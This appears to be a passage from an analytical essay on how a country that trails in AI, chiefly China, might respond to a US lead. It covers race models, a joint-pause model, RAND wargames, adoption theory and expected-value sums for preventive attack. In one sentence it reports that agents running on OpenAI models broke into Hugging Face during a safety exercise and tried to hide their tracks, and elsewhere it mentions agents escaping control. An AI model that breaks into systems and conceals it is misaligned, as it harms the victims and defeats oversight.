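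Tighter controls lengthen the lead in Gan's model. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds a month and a half to the lead, and halving what the follower absorbs adds almost three months. But the follower in these simulations never reacts to the controls, whereas opponents of widening the lead expect it to spend more once it is cut off.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes a rival more likely to race and gives it a reason to attack first. They count both slowing down competitors and refusing to slow down oneself as parts of racing. Amodei proposes only the first, but Beijing may find it hard to distinguish his plan from full racing, because a leader that means to slow down later and one that means to dominate would both begin by tightening controls. The same problem weakens promises of restraint, which a leader seeking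 dominance could also make.

China's behaviour gives this argument some support, since its drive for self-reliance in chips began before the American controls but became more urgent after them. A simple version of Gan's model, in which each side's research speed is constant, shows how much such a reaction could matter. Halving what the follower absorbs adds about four months to the leader's margin, but the follower can cancel that by raising its own research by about 60 percent. This is a smaller increase than it sounds because the follower's own research initially supplies only a fifth of its progress.

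Which side of this dispute is right depends largely on timing. Controls have already set back China's production of AI chips by years, while the Chinese industry they encourage will take years to mature. If the most dangerous systems arrive within two or three years, Amodei's breathing room is probably worth having. If they take ten years, the controls may have helped to create a rival that nobody can slow down. In either case, a wider lead makes American dominance look more likely, which raises π in the inequality for a preventive attack. It should therefore come with some of the reassurances that Patell and Guest describe.

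### Riding out the race

RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy doesn't depend on the size of the lead. Frelinger and Mueller think the danger comes from the expectation that whoever reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Drawing on measures that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry, they want the United States to make its AI industry hard to disrupt and to develop counters to a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Their aim is to avoid disaster however the race goes and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

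Resilience could calm the leader as well as make sabotage less attractive. A government that expects to survive being second for a while has less reason to cut corners, or to attack a rival that is catching up. Likewise, if a trailing China could protect its nuclear forces and power grid against American AI, losing the race would harm it less and it would have less reason for desperate measures.

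Defences can look like preparations for an attack. A shield that stopped Chinese missiles would protect the United States from aggression, but would also let it strike China without fear of retaliation. Protecting data centres and power grids is less ambiguous, since doing so threatens nobody.

### How long a joint pause could hold

If both sides paused, the leader would keep its place and the trailing state would not fall further behind. Gan's paper is mainly about how long such a pause could last, since each government can keep to it or secretly carry on. In the paper's example, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each side, a race is worth 1, and cheating undetected is worth 3.2 to the cheat. If the other side finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheat gets only 1. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 percent.

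Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that cheats later can catch up faster. One that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch the paused leader, but one that cheated after two years would need less than six. Inspectors have less time to detect cheating as the pause continues, so monitoring has to become more intensive and expensive. In the example, monitoring costs more than the pause is worth after 18.9 months.

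| Case | Months to catch a halted leader, at the start | Last month the pause holds |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 12.0 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 12.0 | never |
| Both sides do the same safety research | 12.0 | 25.5 |
| Leader expects 55 percent of control after a race, not 50 | 12.0 | 10.8 |
| Follower's own research runs at 27 percent of the leader's speed, not 13 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
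| Follower has the leader's compute | 4.4 | never |

The dates depend on payoffs that Gan made up, but the differences between the rows are still informative. If the leader expects more than half of the control after a race, the pause ends sooner, because the trailing state gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat.

China may be closer to the 27 percent row than to the main example. In the model, a state with a sixteenth of the leader's compute does research at about a quarter of the leader's speed. If the sixteenfold estimate is right and both countries devote the same share of their compute to research, the pause would hold for about eight months. Export controls that kept China short of compute would then make a pause last longer. But limits on new chips for both sides would too, since the time to catch up stops shrinking if compute stops growing, and Beijing would find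 those limits much easier to accept.

### Talking while one side trails

Washington and Beijing have begun to talk about AI, though not about a pause. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. Trump wanted to call the technology "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but did not adopt it.

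Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun welcomed the US-China AI dialogue in those words and said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. US Treasury Secretary Bessent expected the talks to cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. These dangers threaten both countries whichever is ahead, so neither has to admit anything about its position to discuss them.

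The incident channel could prevent some of the mistakes that make a trailing state dangerous. In July nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their tracks. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry, Beijing might well have taken it for an American attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share.

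Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. Stafford and Trager would expect a trailing state in that position to be the hardest to bargain with, but also the one to which the leader has most reason to offer concessions.

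On 11 November Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Bessent as saying that the dialogue now existed and that the two countries were still setting up the warning channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That exchange could matter more than the warning channel, because if Chinese and American testers came to trust the same methods, Beijing would have better evidence of how far behind it is, and Washington would find it harder to exaggerate the Chinese threat. He did not mention chips or the speed of development, so the talks do not yet address the gap itself.

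## Which factors predict each response?

A trailing state's response depends on its own fears, resources and enemies as well as the leader's conduct. The race models and historical cases each highlight a few of these factors. Exercises in which experts act out an AI crisis combine several, though the players know their decisions won't be carried out.

### What players recommended in RAND's exercises

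RAND says players in its "Day After AGI" exercises act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. They read about an emergency, discuss options from their staffs and recommend a response, while a simulated national security adviser leads the meeting. Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year and more than 1,400 player-hours. Each run lasts two hours, so the average run had about 13 players.

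*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has reached what it considers AGI and asks for government support. The scenario takes the Chinese crash programme as given, so it tests how the United States would react to such a programme, not what would cause one.

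Players often recommended more capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving American labs access to classified data. They disagreed about more aggressive measures. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a stronger response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players who feared falling behind China more than they feared AI itself wanted to hold China back or speed up American work. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

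All the players faced the same scenario, so their beliefs about AGI seem to explain much of their disagreement. But someone who already wanted to confront China might more readily believe in a lasting first-mover advantage, and a two-hour discussion can't show whether the belief or the preference came first.

In another scenario, Cyber Surprise, the United States is behind. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's report on the exercise, describes six sessions in 2025. The players were RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national security officials. They learn that China has built an AI system, LING MAO, that finds and repairs flaws in software. American spies begin to lose their long-standing access to Chinese networks because the system is repairing the flaws they used. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers,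 banks and telecoms companies, as well as Taiwan, where a typhoon is approaching. The evidence suggests that Beijing is responsible but doesn't prove it.

Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use the remaining access before it disappeared. Others raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". They feared a lasting shift in power, which they thought could justify the risk of retaliation.

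These sessions come closer than any other exercise to showing how a state responds to AI inferiority. The players turned quickly to sabotage and theft, but the scenario encouraged this. Their shrinking access gave them a deadline, much as dwindling oil did for Japan in 1941. The attacks had also begun, so some of their proposals were retaliation. They did not know how far comparable American models had progressed, so they suspected, but had not confirmed, that the United States was behind. In Two Moonshots, where China's programme had a year to run, players had more time to consider investment.

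A third RAND game, Breakwater, is about when a country would attack a rival's AI industry and how its beliefs about the pace of AI affect that decision. Its design is the most relevant of the three, but RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) offers only initial observations and hypotheses from early plays.

Nobody played the Chinese government in Two Moonshots or Cyber Surprise. The exercises can suggest how an American government might behave if it fell behind, but a Chinese government has different institutions, different weapons and a different view of what AI is for. The European volume of RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that RAND has since run 17 games in Europe or with European scenarios, but these also leave out the Chinese side. The two-hour format also favours bold proposals such as sabotage, because players don't have to carry them out or deal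 with China's response.

### Whether a state can absorb the technology

Some states would like to match the leader but can't. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that a state's response to a major military innovation depends on how much the innovation costs and how much the armed forces have to change to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory.

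Horowitz calls the first requirement for adoption financial intensity. It depends on the price of each unit and on whether civilian industry already uses the underlying technology, which usually makes it cheaper to adopt. The second is organisational capital, meaning an armed force's ability to change. He measures it by how much the force spends on experiments, how old it is, and how narrowly it defines its main task. An old navy that defines its main task as winning gun battles will find aircraft harder to accept than a new one that defines it as controlling the sea.

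If an innovation is expensive but fits existing habits, rich states adopt it and become stronger. If it is cheap but disruptive, newer or more flexible organisations can overtake the established powers. An innovation that is both expensive and disruptive spreads slowly, so the first state to master it keeps its advantage for longer. A state that can't adopt an innovation can try to counter it, ally with a state that has it, or stay out of the contest.

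Aircraft carriers are Horowitz's best example of an innovation that requires both money and organizational change. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flat deck in 1918, but its air force controlled its naval aircraft for most of the interwar period. By 1941 the United States and Japan were making better use of carriers. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union relied mainly on submarines, bombers and missiles to threaten American carriers, while many American allies depended on the US Navy to protect the seas.

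The theory's predictions differ for each part of AI. Very few states can pay to train a frontier model. Running an open-weight model costs much less, but an army or ministry has to change how it works to get much out of it. Horowitz (2018) argued that AI developed by commercial companies would spread quickly and give the first user only a short advantage, while purely military AI would spread more slowly. The short gap between American and Chinese models fits this view. Chips fit it less well, because a trailing state's money is of little use if the leader forbids the sale.

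The nuclear cases show that the theory is better at explaining which states can compete than which will insist on competing. The Soviet Union in 1945 and China in 1961 were too poor for a crash programme by any ordinary standard, but both went ahead because their rulers could force everyone else to go without. A state's financial capacity therefore depends partly on how much its government can and will take from its people.

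A trailing state could also counter an innovation, an option Horowitz describes, without threatening the leader's projects. It could harden its networks, hide its missiles better and train its officials to spot deepfakes. These measures would reduce what it stands to lose if the leader pulls ahead (L in the inequality for a preventive attack), and so weaken the case for sabotage or war. Most of the race models leave out this response, though it may be the most practical one for a state that can't catch up.

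### The size of the gap and its direction

A small gap makes copying worthwhile, because the trailing state's engineers understand what they take. Consistent with this, East German espionage helped most in industries whose productivity was closest to West Germany's. A small gap can also make a state less careful. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, risk is highest when the gap is small and known, and Stafford and colleagues find that a hostile state slightly behind may gamble on technology it barely understands.

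Models and historical cases differ on the effect of a large gap. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a state that cares little about losing gives up when it is far behind, but the Soviet Union and China both built nuclear bombs from far behind. The bomb was a fixed goal, whereas the AI frontier keeps moving, so a large gap in AI should discourage a state from trying to match the best model much more than from building chips or a secure national model.

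Whether the gap is growing or shrinking probably matters more to the risk of war than its size. In 1941 Japan was more alarmed by how fast its navy would fall behind than by how far behind it already was, whereas a rising state can wait. It is hard to say whether China is catching up or falling behind, because estimates disagree on whether its model gap is growing or shrinking, and its chip production is growing from a low base.

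Knowing the gap accurately may make a trailing state more careful or less. In a chapter of the collection by Perry World House and RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI, when each state must guess the other's capabilities and intentions. She thinks a faster and more open race might be more stable because everyone would have similar expectations. Cyber Surprise gives her some support, since its players knew little about either side's systems and still wanted to escalate. But Japan attacked despite having accurate figures, and the Soviet Union gambled on placing missiles in Cuba within a year of the public exposure of its missile inferiority in 1961.

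Accurate knowledge probably calms a state that has overestimated its rival, as the U-2 photographs calmed Eisenhower. It does little to calm a state whose fears prove justified, as they do when inferiority is confirmed.

### Whether the lead looks decisive and lasting

If a hostile trailing state believes the leader is about to gain a permanent advantage, accepting second place looks more like surrender. Theft and sabotage become more attractive, as does a crash programme if there is time to finish it. Burdette and Demelash's study of preventive attack treats this belief as central, and the players in Two Moonshots split according to whether they held it. RAND has also built this belief into a mathematical model in which a state decides whether to speed up AGI development by weighing the perceived benefit of being first against perceived dangers such as uncontrolled AI and war.

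The belief can matter even if it is wrong. In the same collection as Kreps, Karl Mueller distinguishes what AGI can do from what leaders think it can do. An AI-enabled first strike that disarms a nuclear power may be impossible, but a government might attack to prevent one if it thought its rival was close to being able to launch it. In RAND's 2026 podcast *AGI Rideout*, his colleague David Frelinger adds that countries become hard to predict when their fears rest on guesses about the future, and that some of those fears are "self-induced".

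Other RAND researchers don't think the AI competition has a single finish line. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* compares it to a marathon in which countries spread AI through their economies. RAND (2026) describes five related races, including those for AGI, military use and adoption. It argues that the value of AI will depend on how much remains after the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption, so a country that loses the race to AGI could still do well if it handled that harm better than the winner. A government that believes this has good reason to accept second place at the frontier and compete in other areas, which is roughly what Beijing's public plans describe.

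Belief in very powerful AI does not always push a state towards confrontation. If its leaders mainly fear that nobody could control superintelligence, including the rival that builds it, they gain more from joint restraint than from winning. In Katzke and Futerman's model, each side would hold back if it could verify that the other was holding back too. Some of the Two Moonshots players reasoned similarly. A state's response therefore depends on whether its government fears the rival's victory more than it fears the technology, not just on whether it takes AGI seriously.

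There is fairly good evidence that beliefs matter but poor evidence about which ones Beijing holds, so beliefs are much more useful for explaining a response afterwards than for predicting one.

### Enmity

Enmity is the predictor with the best evidence. Walt found that states respond to threats more than to power alone, and Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, the nuclear programme of a country they had already fought. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model gives a similar result, in which a state that hates losing cuts more corners and one that doesn't mind losing nearly drops out. Britain, a US ally, trails the United States by much more than China does but has shown no interest in sabotaging American AI.

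Enmity predicts sabotage and resistance well, but it doesn't distinguish states that side with the leader from those that want to be independent of it. A country can be friendly to the leader and still refuse to rely on it, as France did when it turned down American Polaris missiles.

Enmity also has little to do with copying. Elon Musk's company distilled another American company's models, and Chinese developers would presumably want American data even if the two governments were on good terms. A state copies whatever is useful and easy to get, though it is more likely to steal weights or classified designs from an enemy.

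Hostile governments can also cooperate on particular dangers. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) describes the United States and China as holding extremely negative views of each other's intentions. But in November 2024 their leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. The agreement was easy to make because neither country gave up anything it wanted, so it doesn't show that Beijing would accept a permanent place behind the United States.

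### Money, chips and talent

A state needs money for a crash programme, but how much it spends depends on political will. After Sputnik, Eisenhower refused a crash programme that the United States could afford, and his successors funded one.

A state's options depend on which of the three resources it has. A state with money but few engineers can buy access, as the United Arab Emirates has done. One with engineers but too few chips can copy the leader's models efficiently, because its engineers can turn those models' outputs into a good product. China has plenty of engineers and money, which explains why its companies stay close to the frontier while its government works to fix the chip shortage. A state with none of the three can do little but use what others sell or give away.

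A shortage of chips makes both stolen weights and a crash programme less useful, though a shortage caused by the leader's export controls also gives the trailing state a reason to build its own chip industry.

A trailing state with weak public support might slow its adoption of AI because of the political risk, even if it had the money and chips to go faster. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on 26 games about economic and social disruption, held between April 2025 and May 2026. Players saw that faster adoption might keep the United States level with China but could put people out of work faster than the government could help them, and they found no easy answer. This evidence is only what players said in a game.

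### Nuclear forces and the means of sabotage

The leader's nuclear weapons discourage an open attack on its data centres, and the trailing state's own nuclear weapons make it easier to survive losing the AI race.

Both effects depend on leaders trusting that their weapons would survive an attack. In the collection by Perry World House and RAND, Fearon argues that they can. A state planning to disarm its enemy with AI could never test the whole operation beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or find other ways to deliver a warhead. In another chapter, Miles Brundage warns that a state could feel compelled to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent. This could happen even if Fearon is right about AI's likely effect on nuclear forces, because a government might believe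 otherwise.

Secure nuclear forces may also encourage smaller attacks. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each can risk limited violence more safely. India and Pakistan fought a limited war at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Similarly, a nuclear-armed trailing state might be unwilling to bomb a data centre but willing to sabotage a training run.

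To carry out sabotage, the trailing state needs spies or hackers with access, and enough knowledge of the leader's work to choose a target. Mueller divides ways to prevent an attack into protecting the target, threatening retaliation, and rewarding the rival for leaving it alone. Threatening retaliation does little to prevent covert sabotage, and protecting the target can prompt the saboteur to act sooner, as the Cyber Surprise players wanted to do when they saw their access disappearing.

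Root's first model predicts mutual sabotage, but no government is known to have damaged a rival's AI training. States able to do so may see little need while the gap is small. Attacks on nuclear programmes, such as Stuxnet, at least show that some governments will use sabotage when frightened enough.

### Regime type and leaders' fear for survival

The evidence on regime type is thin and partly contradictory. *Making It Personal* (Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks, 2014) found that dictatorships built around one person were substantially more likely to pursue nuclear weapons than other regimes. Way and Weeks argue that such leaders value the bomb as protection against being overthrown and have few colleagues who can stop them. Stalin and Mao fit the pattern. But the United States ran the first crash programme for a nuclear bomb, and France built its own under a democratic constitution, so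 regime type does not determine whether a state races.

Regime type may have more effect on how a state races than on whether it does. Beria's project had no independent inspectors, and a Soviet official who opposed it would have risked his life. Eisenhower had to argue with Congress, the newspapers and his own committee. In 1957 that pressure pushed him to spend more, so open debate doesn't always moderate a trailing state. It does make a programme easier for rivals to see, which should make them less likely to overestimate the threat.

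Leaders who expect to lose power if they back down have more reason to gamble. After an ultranationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi in 1930, Japanese politicians knew that accepting an inferior position could get them shot. But leaders can also lose power by gambling. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, and his decision to put missiles in Cuba was among their complaints.

Fear for the regime can even make a trailing state more cautious about AI. China's minister of state security began his list of AI risks with foreign forces using the technology to undermine party rule. A party that fears AI could weaken its control at home may want strong national models, but it also has reason to restrict them tightly and to be suspicious of a system that improves itself. Nobody has tested which motive is stronger.

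### What the leader does

Allies respond to how the leader treats them. Britain stopped building its own missile and bought American ones once the terms were good enough, and Russia stopped accepting a secondary role when it felt that Washington was ignoring it. South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme after the United States withdrew some of its troops from the country. The pattern is fairly consistent, although other things were also changing in each case.

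The effect on rivals is less certain. Moscow's withdrawal of nuclear aid and Washington's chip controls both changed how China pursued its goals without changing the goals.

Cutting off a trailing state's access to chips could make it more likely to use force. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game of *Intelligence Rising* played in Paris by twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are. The warning is plausible, but it was the moderator's ruling and not a decision by the players, so it shows what the game's designers expected.

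In the collection by Perry World House and RAND, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a way to make a state's AI lead less frightening to its rivals without giving up the lead. Leading states and companies would form a cartel to make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for example through watermarks or distinct hardware. Vaynman and Volpe call it a cartel because members would profit from following its rules, for instance by winning government contracts closed to outsiders. If it worked, Beijing could tell that a new American data centre was serving hospitals rather than targeting missiles.

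The proposal suits ordinary military systems better than frontier models, because the same frontier model can write hospital software and find weaknesses in a power grid. The proposal might calm a trailing state that fears a particular weapon, but do little for one that fears the leader's general advantage.

### The factors side by side

The grades in this table are relative to the other factors. "Strong" means statistical studies, cases and models mostly agree, "moderate" means there is decent evidence with clear exceptions, and "weak" means the claim rests on a few examples or an untested argument. No government has publicly accepted proof of its AI inferiority and then responded, so even the evidence for the strong grades comes from other kinds of rivalry.

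| Factor | Crash programme | Steal or copy | Accept or side with the leader | Threaten, sabotage or attack | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | Less needed while copying works | More productive | Less likely for a rival | Less tempting | Moderate |
| Widening gap | More likely if the goal is fixed | More likely | More likely for a friend | More likely for a rival | Weak |
| Belief that the lead will be decisive and lasting | More likely if there is time | More likely | Less likely for a rival, more for a friend | More likely | Moderate |
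| Enmity | More likely | Little effect on copying | Less likely | More likely | Strong |
| Money, chips and talent | More feasible | Talent makes it pay | Less necessary | Little direct effect | Moderate |
| Secure nuclear forces | Less urgent | Little effect | Easier to bear | Open attack less likely, covert sabotage perhaps more | Moderate |
| Means of sabotage | Little effect | Same access helps theft | Less likely for a rival | More likely, above all if the means are about to disappear | Weak for AI |
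| Personal rule or a leader's fear of losing power | More likely | Unclear | Less likely | More likely | Weak |
| Leader shares, reassures and keeps its word | Less likely | Less needed | More likely | Less likely | Moderate for friends, weak for rivals |

A widening gap leads a friendly state to ask for better terms and a hostile state to look for ways to stop the leader. Secure nuclear forces reduce the fear that a decisive lead would otherwise cause. Whether a state is friendly or hostile therefore indicates the direction of its response, and the other factors mostly affect how strongly it responds.

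### A hostile great power close behind

China in 2026 is the obvious example. Its models are about six to eight months behind, its nuclear forces are secure for now, and its engineers can use whatever they copy. The factors predict heavy copying, steady spending on chips and frequent espionage, but no emergency AGI programme or open attack. This is close to what China is doing, but the case helped suggest several of the factors, so the match doesn't test them.

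The inequality for a preventive attack leads to the same conclusion. Suppose Beijing sees a 30 percent chance of American dominance and a 30 percent chance that an attack would prevent it. Suppose also that its nuclear forces limit the loss from American dominance to 60 out of 100. The expected benefit of an attack is then 0.3 × 0.3 × 60 = 5.4, far below the assumed loss of 30 from a missile strike but above the loss of 2 from covert sabotage. If Beijing has refrained from sabotage, it may think the chance of dominance is below 30 percent or expect more severe American retaliation.

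A trailing United States would have better means of attack than a trailing China. The Cyber Surprise sessions suggest that its officials would consider sabotage and theft within days. An American government is also likely to see higher stakes than a Chinese one, since several of its leading figures already describe AI as a race that somebody will win. On these factors, the United States might be more dangerous to overtake than China, although it would still face Chinese nuclear weapons.

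### The same power far behind

China could fall further behind if distillation stopped working, the rules on renting chips held, and American companies used their unreleased models to speed up their own research. Its response would then depend mainly on what it thought being second would mean for it.

If Chinese leaders saw AI as something like electricity, they could stop trying to match the best American models and concentrate on factories, robots and defences against American AI. They would probably keep the chip programme. Outside observers would find it hard to tell this strategy from giving up the race for good.

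If China's leaders thought the American lead would soon be permanent, they would have more reason to steal weights, since copying answers would no longer keep them close and a crash programme would take too long. Sabotage would also become more attractive. But if the chance of American dominance rose to 80 percent while better American defences cut the chance of a successful attack to 20 percent, the expected benefit of a strike would be 0.8 × 0.2 × 60 = 9.6, still too little to justify one. If China also lost confidence in its nuclear forces, the loss from American dominance could rise from 60 to 100, and a strike would be worthwhile if it had more than a 37.5 percent chance of working.

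The most dangerous combination is therefore a widening gap, a belief that the lead will last, and doubt that the trailing state's nuclear deterrent will survive. Removing any one of the three would weaken the case for war, and the leading state can do more about China's confidence in its deterrent than about its views on AGI.

### A friendly middle power

Britain, Japan and South Korea have little reason to attack American AI. Suppose one of them were 80 percent sure of American dominance, expected to lose only 10 points out of 100 if it happened, and had a 5 percent chance of preventing it by sabotage. The expected gain would be 0.4 points, less than the small loss assumed for covert sabotage, even without counting the damage to its alliance. Its main choice is how much to depend on the United States.

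Horowitz's theory is most useful here. A middle power that can't pay for a frontier model can still benefit a lot from other people's models if its armed forces and ministries are willing to change, while one with a rigid bureaucracy might buy the best American system and gain very little from it. The gap in test scores would be a very poor guide to which of the two was better off.

The leading state's reliability as a supplier is the factor most likely to change a friendly state's response. A country that trusts that its access will last will probably buy models, keep a modest national programme for sensitive work, and save its money for other things. If Washington cut it off, as the shutdown of Fable 5 showed it could, the country would have more reason to build its own model, join a group of other middle powers or download Chinese weights. Few could afford to follow France's independent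 route, because models go out of date in months, so many would probably come to depend on both American and Chinese suppliers.
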